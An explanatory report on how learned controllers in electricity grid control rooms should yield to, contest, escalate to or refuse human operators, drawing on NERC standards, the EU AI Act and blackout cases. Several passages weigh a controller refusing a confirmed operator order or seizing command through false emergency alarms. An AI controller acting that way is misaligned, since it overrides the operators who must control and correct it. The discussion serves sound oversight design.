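# How learned controllers should defer to human operators in critical infrastructure control rooms

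## What happens in a grid control room, and what would a learned controller do there?

A grid control room is where a small team runs the high-voltage network of lines, transformers and substations that carries electricity from generators to cities, factories and local distribution companies. The certified operators on shift have authority over the network and are responsible for keeping it within its operating limits, which are the maximum flows and the voltage ranges that are safe for equipment and the wider system. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and automatic devices may then disconnect it, which pushes its load onto neighbouring lines.

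Software has long done most of the calculating in grid control rooms. Newer tools also recommend actions, and researchers have trained programs that choose control actions themselves. Designers of such programs must decide when the software should carry out an operator's command, when it should object, when it should hand the decision to a person, and whether it should ever refuse. Similar questions arise in railways, chemical works and nuclear plants. Grids are a good case to work from because they already have written rules about who must obey whom.

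### An operator's shift

Every few seconds, measurements of power flow, voltage and switch position arrive from the substations. Some readings come late, some are wrong, and no network has a meter everywhere. A program called a state estimator therefore works out the voltages across the whole grid that best fit the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. Later calculations start from this estimate, so an error in it spreads to all of them.

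Other programs then check whether the grid is N-1 secure, meaning that it would stay within its limits after the loss of any single listed element, such as a line, transformer or generator. Engineers call such a sudden loss a contingency. They judge a switching action both by the flows it produces now and by how well the grid could survive the next contingency.

Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, watched eight operators in a control room of TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch transmission grid, over the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next. Regular operators each looked after a region, where they coordinated maintenance crews and carried out planned switching. Senior operators took over the harder cases and watched for congestion, which occurs when flows approach or exceed what a line or transformer can carry. One problem that day had not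 been forecast. In one case the remedy was to have a power plant cut its output, and protocol required the operators to wait for the power company's answer before continuing. These observations cover only one day in one control room, but they fit with *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, in which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report from work with the French and Dutch grid companies that engineers think up remedies by hand, test each one in a simulator, and have few tools that suggest remedies.

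The cheapest remedy is usually to change the grid's layout. Inside a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one bar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two separate nodes, and power redistributes over the remaining paths. If switching is not enough, operators pay generators to change their output, which is called redispatch. They can also adjust voltage by changing transformer settings. In critical situations, Koster notes, they may knowingly run part of the grid for a while without its usual backup. As a last resort, they cut off customers to save the rest of the system, which is called load shedding.

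How far operators can impose these measures depends on the state of the grid. Koster found that during an alert at TenneT, a generator may decline a request to reduce output, and the operators then have to buy the reduction. In an emergency, they can instruct the plant directly, without its consent.

### Who can command whom

North American rules divide authority among three kinds of organisation. A transmission operator runs the lines and substations in its area. A balancing authority matches generation and imports to demand, which holds the system's frequency near 60 hertz. A reliability coordinator has the highest authority and watches a wider region, which may contain many transmission operators and balancing authorities.

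An Operating Instruction is a command to change or preserve the state of the system. The reliability coordinator can issue one to any transmission operator, balancing authority, power plant operator or distribution company in its region. A transmission operator can instruct the balancing authority, plants and distribution companies in its area, and the balancing authority can instruct the transmission operator in turn. Recipients must comply, with a few exceptions. One organisation can hold several of these roles. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states and the District of Columbia, is the reliability coordinator, transmission operator and balancing authority for its region. In Europe, a single transmission system operator, such as TenneT, typically both runs the network and keeps it in balance.

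The operator at the console may be passing on an instruction from a reliability coordinator who can see trouble two states away. Software with data from only one area could wrongly classify such an order as unjustified.

### Fixed automation and learned controllers

A lot of grid equipment already acts without human approval. Automatic devices called protection disconnect equipment within fractions of a second, based on settings that an engineer has chosen. For example, a breaker opens if the current exceeds a certain value for a certain time. Other automatic systems adjust generators every few seconds according to a formula. People can get these settings wrong, but anyone with the documents can read the rule and predict what the device will do.

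A learned controller is software that chooses control actions based at least partly on training with data or simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes one that practised on a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines, where it could act every five minutes. It tried switching actions, received a score based on how much the lines were overloaded, and over many rounds came to favour the actions that scored well. A conventional optimiser handled redispatch alongside it. In earlier tests, the two together had kept the simulated grid running in 82% of cases, against 75% for redispatch alone, and had cut the cost of redispatch by 60%.

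The same researchers then tested the program's switching plans against errors in the wind forecast. They raised or lowered all wind output by 10%, or moved a quarter of it from one side of the grid to the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share did much worse than leaving the grid alone, with overloads the paper calls "potentially disastrous". A human planner with a bad forecast can also make things worse, but a learned controller's rule is stored in numerical weights, so people can find its fragile actions only by testing.

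Agents built on large language models differ even more from fixed automation. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that such agents can compose new sequences of actions, call on outside tools and change tactics while they run. A relay can fail to trip or trip when it should not, but little else can go wrong with it.

### Advising, sharing the work, acting alone

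The importance of deference depends on what the software can do by itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements. In the most cautious one, software gathers information and may suggest options, but only the operator acts. In joint decision-making, the operator and the software can each observe, decide and act, so each has to know what the other is doing. Under full AI-based control, the software runs whole functions, the operator directs them at a higher level, and people need a way to step back in when something fails.

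TenneT's GridOptions tool is one of the first tools described as AI to be used in a transmission control room. As Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool*, it recommends substation layouts that would relieve congestion over the following day. Operators consult it in the evening, when they check whether the next day's grid looks secure. The first version covered nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt network. The tool computes flows for every permitted layout in each period of the day, both with the grid intact and with an element lost, and keeps the layouts that stay within limits for long stretches. It combines these into plans for the whole day that balance reducing line loading against limiting the amount of switching. It then selects some 20 to 30 plans and runs a more exact calculation on them. The operator compares these plans in a table and picks one, or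 none. Fairly simple plans often lowered the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%.

TenneT limited the first deployment to a fixed shortlist of plans, which was more restrictive than the algorithm required. Computing new plans every evening took too long, and operators would have needed time to understand each unfamiliar plan before daring to use it. The developers meant to update the shortlist about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

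Information also flows only from the tool to the operator, an arrangement Koster calls "one-directional". Leyli-abadi and colleagues list missing features, such as a way for operators to enter a plan of their own and compare it with the recommended ones. Koster also sketched patterns of closer collaboration for different timescales, but these are only designs. GridOptions is also not a learned controller in the sense used here. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a combination of dynamic programming, a standard method for optimising a sequence of steps, and rules of thumb from grid practice. It shows how far one grid company has let software contribute to the decision, but it is not evidence of how operators would work with a trained program.

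Other grid organisations are about as cautious. Aftab Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote on October 19, 2026, after a PJM conference on AI, that the company was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion mattered more than ever. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, lists uses that include forecasting, outage planning and operator training. PJM already uses a tool built with Google's Tapestry project, but it is for reviewing applications from new power plants, not for real-time operation. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) judged that tools for optimising grid layout were still in test environments or gave only limited support in control rooms. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation from a US national laboratory, also describes AI as the operator's assistant,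 and names as obstacles the shortage of training data and extreme events that training would not have covered.

Learned controllers elsewhere act without step-by-step approval. The best-documented case is a chemical plant in Japan, where a program ran a distillation column for almost a year in a field test. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Fuxjäger and colleagues also used. Yokogawa (2023), the automation company that co-developed it, then announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, would officially adopt it. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the program is still in use, on a process that had been hard to automate.

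A larger case followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated programs of the same type control the removal of acid gases. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that they do so "directly and autonomously". Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes how Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in force. The companies were still evaluating the result at the time. Most of the information about both plants comes from the vendor, so claims about performance call for some caution, but the two cases do establish that such programs can act alone in a working plant. Entrusting a distillation column to software also risks much less than entrusting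 a transmission grid to it, because one wrong switching action on a grid can black out people far from the control room.

### Yield, contest, escalate, refuse

A tool that only advises cannot control equipment, so it cannot disobey anyone. Software that can act needs a deference policy, a rule set in advance that determines which of four responses the software gives to a command.

To yield is to carry out the operator's command, or to stop when told to, without delay. Suppose the controller is adjusting a transformer's voltage in steps when the operator learns that a technician is on the way to inspect the transformer and tells the controller to stop. The controller stops at the step it has reached, without finishing the series or asking why.

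Contesting a command means stating an objection, a reason and an alternative before the command takes effect, then following the operator's confirmed decision. For example, an operator orders a line out of service at two o'clock for planned maintenance. The controller calculates that, with this line out, the failure of a neighbouring one would overload a transformer, so it reports this and proposes waiting until demand falls at seven. The operator knows that the crew is available only that afternoon and confirms the order, so the controller takes the line out of service.

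A controller escalates when it passes a decision to the operator, or to a higher human authority, because it should not settle the matter alone. It can do this without first receiving a command. Suppose an overload is building, and the controller can either pay a wind farm to cut its output or accept an hour without backup on part of the network. Choosing between them means weighing money against the risk of a blackout, so the controller presents both options to the operator. If either option would load a neighbouring company's lines, the decision may have to go on to the reliability coordinator.

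A controller refuses when it does not carry out a command even after the operator has confirmed it. For example, an operator orders a line back into service while the records still show a repair crew working on it. The controller objects, the operator confirms the order, and the controller still does not energize the line.

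## What do today's rules say about refusing an order and overriding an AI?

If a distribution company were ordered to energize a line with a repair crew still on it, standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) would give it written grounds to refuse. NERC writes and enforces mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, which take effect in the United States after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They bind companies and, through them, the people on shift. The rules and advice on AI instead address how people can keep control over what software does.

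### When a company may decline an order

NERC's rules on obeying orders are in TOP-001, its standard for transmission operations. *TOP-001-6* took effect on April 1, 2024, two years after FERC approved it. This version was probably still current in 2026. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), from late March, has only two entries, and neither is a revision of TOP-001.

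The recipient of an Operating Instruction must comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate "safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements". These exceptions apply whether the instruction comes from a transmission operator or a balancing authority. For example, a plant that has just shut down cannot raise its output, and a running plant could decline an increase that would push a transformer past its rating or breach an environmental permit.

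A company that does not comply with an order must have relied on an existing requirement, and it has to produce a copy of that rule, rating, regulation or statute. An engineer's opinion that the order was unwise would not be enough, nor would a forecast that it would cause trouble elsewhere on the grid. A recipient might decline an order that would force it to break a NERC standard, since those standards are themselves regulatory requirements, but TOP-001 does not settle whether it may.

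These exceptions allow a company to refuse an order but do not require it to. In a bad enough emergency, a plant manager could run a transformer above its rating and accept the damage, as long as no other law forbids it.

Under TOP-001, a recipient that cannot comply with an instruction must inform whoever issued it. The standard sets no deadline for this and does not require the recipient to propose an alternative. Many violations of the standard can receive different severity grades, but disobeying an instruction without a valid exception is always graded "severe", as is failing to report an inability to comply.

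A companion standard, IRO-001-4 (NERC, 2015), covers orders from a reliability coordinator. It makes the coordinator responsible for acting or directing others to act, and gives recipients the same exceptions.

People can also object before they receive an order. NERC's definition of an Operating Instruction excludes discussion of the options for solving a problem, so a plant operator who asks whether a change could wait an hour is not refusing an order.

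When operating limits are in dispute, NERC requires the transmission operator to "operate to the most limiting parameter". For example, if the companies at either end of a line have calculated limits of 900 and 1,000 megawatts, the operator must respect the 900-megawatt limit. This settles the disagreement quickly but leaves some capacity unused. A learned controller could follow the same rule if its limit for a line differed from the operator's. However, transmission operators must use the reliability coordinator's method to determine whether a flow exceeds a limit, so a figure that a program had inferred from data would not count as a limit in this sense. The rule also doesn't help in choosing between two remedies that both respect every limit.

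### Repeating an order back

People sometimes mishear spoken orders. Under NERC's *COM-002-4*, a person who receives a spoken instruction from another person repeats it, though not necessarily word for word, and waits for the issuer to confirm that the repetition is correct. The issuer gives the instruction again if the repetition is wrong or the receiver asks to hear it again, and takes some other action if there is no answer or the receiver has not understood. ERCOT (2021), which runs most of the Texas grid, calls this "3-part communication" in its operating procedures.

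Companies must train operators in the procedure before those operators use it. Reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators must also check at least once a year whether their staff follow it. Leaving out the repetition during an emergency is a moderate violation, or a severe one if it leads to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading failures.

The procedure tests only whether the receiver heard the order correctly, so someone who accurately repeats a dangerous instruction has complied with COM-002.

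It also covers only conversations between two people, so a command to a controller would fall outside it, whether typed or spoken. The idea could still be useful for software. A typed command will not be misheard, but a program may apply it to the wrong equipment, especially if it has to interpret ordinary language. Repeating the command word for word would not reveal that mistake. The operator would be more likely to catch it if the program listed the breakers it was about to operate and the final position of each.

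### When coordinators disagree about an emergency

NERC's *IRO-014-3 — Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* requires a reliability coordinator that identifies an emergency to notify the other affected coordinators. If their own data lead them to a different conclusion, every affected coordinator must still operate as though the emergency exists while the disagreement lasts. The coordinator that identified the emergency draws up a plan, and the others must carry it out unless doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

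These exceptions are slightly narrower than those in TOP-001 because they omit physical impossibility, which NERC includes elsewhere in the same standard, in the rule on requests for assistance. The omission probably matters little, since nobody can carry out an impossible step, but a coordinator would have no written excuse to cite.

The rule probably exists because delay can do more harm than a false alarm. Preparing for an emergency that doesn't exist wastes money and may force some generators to change their output unnecessarily, but arguing about a real one can use up the time needed to stop it.

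Only half of this arrangement suits a learned controller. If the operator declares an emergency that the controller's calculations don't show, the controller can act as though the emergency exists. But if the controller detects an emergency and the operator disagrees, the same rule would oblige the operator to follow the controller's plan. That is tolerable between coordinators because each is an accountable organisation with certified staff. A controller with the same right could take command of the control room by raising an alarm, and one faulty sensor might be enough to trigger a false alarm. Operators could take the controller's alarms seriously without having to follow its plans.

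### The company answers for its software

None of these duties applies directly to a controller. TOP-001 binds four kinds of organisation: balancing authorities, transmission operators, plant operators and distribution companies. Under the definition ERCOT uses, a system operator is "an individual at a control center". An explanatory note in TOP-001 lists "automated software systems" among the resources available to an operator. In legal terms, a learned controller is therefore equipment, and the company that runs it is responsible for what it does.

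The consequences of refusing an order depend on where the controller is. If it runs a power plant and declines an electronic instruction from the transmission operator, the refusal counts as the plant company's own, and the company has committed a severe violation unless a documented requirement justifies the refusal. If the controller works inside the transmission operator's own control room and takes commands from a human operator at the next desk, TOP-001's exceptions do not apply, because they govern orders between organisations. The transmission company can decide how its software should respond, although it keeps its general duty to maintain the reliability of its area.

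Some of the rules would be easy to copy into a deference policy. A company could give its controller a closed list of grounds for refusal, each supported by a document, and have it immediately report every refusal and the ground for it. The controller could also easily keep the evidence that TOP-001 requires. Companies must keep operator logs and voice recordings for only 90 days in most cases, and a controller could store the data behind each decision for much longer.

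The judgement needed to apply the exceptions is harder to reproduce in a controller. For example, whether energizing a line would violate a safety requirement depends on whether a work crew is still there. A human operator can phone the crew, but a controller may have only a work record that nobody has updated since the crew left. It might then refuse a safe order, even though it documented the refusal correctly.

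TOP-001 also requires companies to let operators approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and of monitoring and assessment tools. Companies must notify the reliability coordinator of planned outages, and of unplanned ones that last 30 minutes or more. A learned controller would probably count as such equipment. If so, a vendor could not take it offline for an update without the consent of the operators on shift, and the company would have to report any failure that lasted 30 minutes or more.

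### European orders depend on the state of the grid

The European Union's system operation guideline, a binding regulation from 2017, instead makes the grid operator's duty to coordinate with others depend on the state of the grid, which can be normal, alert, emergency, blackout or restoration. In the normal and alert states, a transmission system operator must assess the effects of a planned remedial action together with the power plants and distribution companies it affects. In the more serious states, it must coordinate with them as far as possible. Once it activates the measure, the plants and distribution companies connected to its network must carry out its instructions.

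That provision has no list of exceptions like NERC's, so a European plant's grounds for declining an order would have to come from elsewhere, such as national safety law or its connection agreement. The arrangement fits the difference between alerts and emergencies that Koster saw at TenneT.

Under rules of this kind, a controller at a power plant would need to know which state the transmission system operator had determined, because the plant could negotiate over a measure during an alert but would have to carry out the same measure in an emergency. If the controller worked out the state from its own measurements, it could reach a different result from the operator and mistake an instruction for a request, or a request for an instruction.

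### NERC's advice on AI

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. It recommended that the operator have the final input on actions an AI system generates, and that automation defer to a human in conditions outside the range it was trained for. The white paper is advice, so a company that ignored it would not be violating a standard. Neither of the two ballots that the New York State Reliability Council listed in March 2026 concerned AI, though that list covers only what was up for a vote at the time.

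The recommendation about final input is easy to follow when software only advises. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes such decision support, in which machine learning gives operators real-time insights and recommendations so that they can decide faster. For software that acts by itself, "final input" could mean that the operator approves each action beforehand or that the operator can cancel it afterwards. The power to cancel is much weaker, because reversing the first switching step will not stop a cascade that has already started.

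Software can defer outside its trained range only if it can recognise that it has left that range. In tests by Fuxjäger and colleagues, wind forecast errors made some actions harmful, and those errors were not unusual. The software could classify a day with such errors as normal and not hand over control.

The recommendation also fits awkwardly with the presumption in IRO-014, which requires operators to act as though a disputed emergency is real. Training is least likely to have covered an unusual emergency, so that is when the controller would hand its work back to the operators. Both rules are cautious, but if the emergency were disputed, the operators would have to take on that work and respond to the danger without the controller's help.

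### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, legally requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

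Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A grid company that built its own controller would be both provider and deployer.

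Halting in a safe state can conflict with stopping at once. Suppose a controller has opened one line and is about to close another when the operator presses the stop button. Stopping immediately could leave the grid weaker than finishing the sequence or undoing it would. Article 14 does not define a safe state, so the provider would have to work out in advance what it is at each step.

### Which controllers the Act covers

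Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Whether a system falls in this category depends largely on the meaning of "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised in July 2026.

A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property. According to the explanatory notes, the provider determines that purpose. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as assisting users, optimising performance or automation do not qualify, unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The law firm analysis *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (White & Case,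 2026) concludes that the change draws fewer operational tools into the high-risk category, and confirms that it affects the entry on critical infrastructure.

Grid software is hard to classify under this definition. A learned controller would probably qualify, even if its vendor presented it as performance optimisation to cut redispatch costs, because a wrong switching action could black out a hospital. TenneT's GridOptions tool has a better case for falling outside the definition, since an operator would have to act on a bad recommendation before it could cause harm.

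The 2024 Act's explanatory notes describe the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but that it does not need in order to function. A fire alarm system in a data centre fits that description, but a program that ran much of a grid's routine switching might not, because the grid would depend on it. The wording could therefore be read to exempt a controller from the oversight duty because it is indispensable, though that would be a strange result and a regulator might well reject it.

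A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions. The provider must document this assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation.

### When the oversight duty starts

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to grid controllers. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on August 2, 2026. The amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and, as White & Case explain, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the duties start on August 2, 2028. The regulation amends no article between 11 and 17, so Article 14 keeps its 2024 wording.

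A weaker training duty already applies in the European Union, where providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026, the EU has stated expressly that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. NERC's training requirement is stricter but covers a much simpler subject. Operators may not issue any instruction until they have completed training in their company's communication rules.

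### Whether an AI may refuse

None of these texts directly addresses a controller that refuses a confirmed order. TOP-001 covers refusals, but only by companies. NERC's white paper and Article 14 cover what people can do about an AI's actions, but not how the AI should treat an order.

The white paper comes closest to ruling out refusal. It recommends that the operator have the final input, so a controller that keeps refusing after the operator confirms an order seems to go against that advice. But the recommendation concerns actions that the AI generates, and here the operator chose the action.

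Article 14 leaves more room. If the operator can switch the controller off and open or close the breaker by another route, a refusal delays the operator but can still be overridden. If every command has to pass through the controller, its refusal is final, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to let people override the system. A provider could reply that Article 14 exists to reduce risks to health and safety, and that keeping a line dead while a crew works on it reduces those risks. No regulator has had to rule on this argument, because the duty does not yet apply.

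Other rules differ on how far automation may resist an operator. For instance, nuclear rules require certain automatic safety actions to run to completion once started, while security guidance for AI in industrial control recommends keeping a human in the loop.

A company that copied TOP-001's grounds for refusing an order into its controller would change their effect. A person who receives an order that would exceed an equipment rating may refuse it, or may carry it out and accept the damage to keep the power on. A controller that always refused these orders would take the second option away from the people on shift, and TOP-001 does not prevent a company from installing such a controller.

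## How does the N-1 rule help judge a command?

A command can keep all equipment within its ratings and still leave the grid one failure away from a blackout. Grid companies check for this danger with contingency analysis, the calculation behind the N-1 rule, and a controller could run the same calculation on each command before carrying it out. A failed check gives the controller good grounds to object, but not by itself to refuse, because operators sometimes have sound reasons to run a grid that fails it.

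### Removing one element at a time

Contingency analysis starts from the state estimator's voltages and flows. The program removes the first element on a list, recalculates the flows through the rest of the grid and compares them with the operating limits. It then puts the element back and repeats the process for each remaining element on the list. European transmission system operators must do this at least every 15 minutes under the EU's system operation guideline, which is available on EUR-Lex.

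Each company draws up its own list of contingencies. The list includes failures of single elements. Under the guideline, it also includes some failures of several elements from one cause, if their impact would be high or the weather makes them much more likely. For instance, two circuits on the same towers might go on the list as one contingency when a storm approaches. A command that passed the check in the morning can therefore fail it in the afternoon, even if the flows are the same.

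Full recalculation for a long list takes time, so programs often use a linear approximation. When line *k* fails, every other line *l* picks up a fixed share, *d*, of the power that *k* was carrying:

new flow on *l* = old flow on *l* + *d* × old flow on *k*

Engineers call *d* a distribution factor. It depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of the lines but not on how much power is flowing, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it until the layout changes. When *d* is negative, losing *k* reduces the load on *l*. The formula doesn't work if *k* was the only link between two parts of the grid, because its power then has no other path.

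Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 500 megawatts (MW), carry 900 MW from a group of power plants to a city that has no other supply. Each line carries 300 MW. If one fails, its flow divides equally between the other two, so *d* is one half and each then carries 300 + ½ × 300 = 450 MW. That is below the 500 MW limit, so the three lines are N-1 secure.

In their survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) note that the linear formula neglects voltage limits and reactive power, the part of alternating current power that supports voltage without delivering net energy. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, traced the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 to oscillations and to gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, problems that a check of line flows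 alone would have missed.

The formula also leaves out stability, which includes whether generators stay in step after a fault. ČEPS, the Czech grid company, checks this every minute with a separate program, according to ENTSO-E's factual report on a blackout, *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025). The program calculates how long a short circuit could last before a nearby generator lost step, and anything under 100 milliseconds counts as a violation.

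The basic calculation also does not follow a cascade. If removing one line overloads another, the program reports the overload but does not calculate what happens once protection disconnects the second line too.

### An order to take a line out

Now the operator orders one of the three lines out of service for maintenance. The other two will carry 450 MW each, which is within their limits, so a controller that checked only the resulting flows would find nothing wrong. But if one of those two lines then failed, all of its power would shift to the other, so *d* is 1. The last line would carry 450 + 450 = 900 MW, or 180% of its limit. Protection would probably disconnect it, and the city would lose power.

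The controller can contest the order by reporting this figure and proposing to cut the transfer to 500 MW before opening the line. Each remaining line would then carry 250 MW, and the loss of one would put exactly 500 MW on the other. Opening the line first would leave the grid unable to withstand the loss of another line while the plants reduced their output. The plan also costs money, because the plants have to cut their output by 400 MW and generators near the city have to replace it. If there are no such generators, the operator would have to wait for demand to fall.

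A real order of this kind went badly wrong in Germany in 2006. The grid company E.ON Netz had agreed to switch off the Conneforde-Diele line on November 5 at a shipyard's request. According to a timeline from Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group, EPRG (2024), the shipyard asked on November 3 to do this three hours earlier, and E.ON agreed without changing the congestion forecast it had sent to other grid companies. At 9:30 pm on November 4, its staff concluded from experience, without an N-1 calculation, that the outage would be secure. They switched off the line eight minutes later.

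Later calculations in the investigators' interim report (ENTSO-E archive, 2006) confirmed that parts of E.ON's grid and some of its links to neighbours had not been N-1 secure. The staff had not simulated a related layout change at the Landesbergen substation either. The disturbance split the European grid into three islands and cut off more than 15 million households, according to Modern Power Systems. The neighbouring company RWE had run an N-1 check that evening and found its own area heavily loaded but secure, so a controller that modelled only one area could also have missed the danger.

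Some companies already simulate switching programmes beforehand. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) proposed going further, with a tool that would simulate all the switching due in a given period, both in the planned sequence and out of sequence, and recommend steps to take before or after each programme so that the grid could better withstand a failure. A learned controller would need much the same ability in order to contest a command by proposing an alternative.

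### Why an operator may go ahead anyway

The operator in the example could have several good reasons to confirm the order, one being that the job is short. If each of the two remaining lines fails about once a year, the chance that either fails during a two-hour job is roughly 1 in 2,200. If a failure blacked out the city for three hours, the expected loss would be a little over 1 megawatt-hour, while avoiding the risk would mean shifting 800 megawatt-hours of generation. The N-1 rule does not account for these odds, since it treats every contingency on the list alike. The calculation would change in a thunderstorm, when failures are more likely and tend to happen together, or if the blackout could spread beyond the city.

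European law does not always require a transmission system operator to meet the N-1 criterion. The guideline exempts the operator during a switching sequence and while it prepares and activates a remedy. Unless the member state decides otherwise, the operator is also exempt when a failure would have only local consequences within its area. A controller that refused every order that failed the check would therefore enforce a stricter rule than the law does.

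The operator may also be relying on a remedy that will be applied after the failure. Preventive security means arranging the grid beforehand so that no listed failure breaks a limit, for example by cutting the transfer to 500 MW. Under corrective security, the operator accepts that a failure may cause a temporary overload and has an action ready to remove it in time. Lines and transformers heat up slowly, so they can often carry more than their normal limit for a short period. The guideline allows such an overload if the remedy can take effect within that period.

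ČEPS used both approaches on the day of the Czech blackout. That morning it calculated that losing V411, a 400-kilovolt line, would load a transformer at the Hradec substation to 114.5%. ENTSO-E reports that ČEPS accepted this because the transformer could run at up to 120% for three hours, and because operators had layout changes ready at two substations. They had already made a different layout change as a preventive measure.

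In the three-line example, a load of 180% would leave far less time. The operator might instead rely on an automatic scheme that disconnects 400 MW of generation at the plants and 400 MW of demand in the city as soon as the second line fails. A controller that left this scheme out of its calculation would object to an order the operator had already made safe. Including the scheme creates a different risk, because the controller would then accept an order that is safe only if the scheme works.

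Restoring supply is another reason to accept a failed check. Suppose two of the three lines are out and half the city is without power. Customers reconnected over the last line would lose power again if it failed, but keeping them disconnected guarantees the loss of supply that the N-1 rule is supposed to prevent.

Finally, the operator may have information that the model lacks. V411 failed because a conductor broke at a loose joint, which oEnergetice.cz's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis* attributes to an earlier faulty repair. If a maintenance crew had phoned in a warning about the joint, the contingency program would still have treated V411 as healthy. But an operator could reasonably have ordered the line out of service, even though the rest of the grid would then have failed an N-1 check.

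In all these cases, contesting the command delays the operator by a few seconds and might reveal a real mistake. Refusing it would block a choice that may well be right.

### Normal, alert and emergency

The European definitions of the grid's state depend largely on contingency analysis. In the normal state, flows and voltages are within limits and would still be within them after any listed contingency, once remedies had taken effect. The grid is in an alert state if it is within limits now but at least one listed contingency would break them even after remedies. It is in an emergency state if a limit is already broken. Other triggers include a prolonged shortage of reserves, which can cause an alert, and the loss of essential control room tools for more than 30 minutes, which counts as an emergency.

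The example grid is in the normal state with all three lines in service. Opening one line for maintenance during a 900 MW transfer would put the grid into an alert state, unless the operator had an effective remedy. If a second line then failed, the last line would be overloaded and the grid would be in an emergency state. Cutting the transfer to 500 MW before opening the line would keep the grid in the normal state throughout.

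A simple pass or fail is most useful in the normal state. In an emergency, every available action may fail the N-1 check, including doing nothing. Suppose the last line is carrying 900 MW and the operator orders the line under maintenance back into service, now that the crew has left. Each line would then carry 450 MW, and losing either would still overload the other, so the order fails the check. The order is still clearly right because it removes the existing overload. The controller should compare the grid with and without the command, and object only if the command makes things worse or a clearly better action is available.

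However, operators still consider N-1 after customers have lost power, and may delay reconnecting some of them so that others are less likely to lose power again. While restoring supply after the Czech blackout, ČEPS stopped reconnecting customers at 2:20 pm because another failure could have loaded line V208 to as much as 180%. It ordered a gas-fired plant to start and resumed reconnecting customers almost an hour later, once the plant was connected.

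### When the grid model is wrong

Cassiadoro and colleagues explain that modelling errors can cause a contingency program to raise false alarms or, worse, hide a problem that needs action. Companies often set their limits with one model and check for violations with another, more detailed one, so the two may not match.

In the three-line example, if someone had entered a limit of 440 MW instead of 500 MW, the program would report a violation even with all three lines in service, since a failure would put 450 MW on each of the other two. NERC's rule of operating to the most limiting value would not correct this, because the wrong limit is the lower one. An error that hides a violation is more dangerous. If the model showed all three lines in service when one was already out, the program would predict 450 MW on each remaining line after a failure, when the only line left would actually have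 to carry 900 MW.

Missing data can be just as harmful. In the Czech Republic, the grid company had measurements for only about a third of renewable output and estimated the rest. During the incident, the current on V208 rose above 900 amperes, more than its meters could measure. Operators could not tell which plants had stopped producing. One large unit had lost all its output while its circuit breaker remained closed, and the operators learned this by phone more than five minutes later. A learned controller using the same data feed would have had the same gaps and would not have received the phone call.

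An objection is more useful if it includes the predicted loading and the data behind it, because the operator may know that an input is wrong. A predicted loading of 180% is probably a real problem even if the model is somewhat inaccurate, but 101% may not be, and 98% can turn out to be one.

### When more than one thing fails

After one failure, operators are supposed to readjust the grid so that it can survive another. In the Czech incident on July 4, 2025, they had almost no time to do so.

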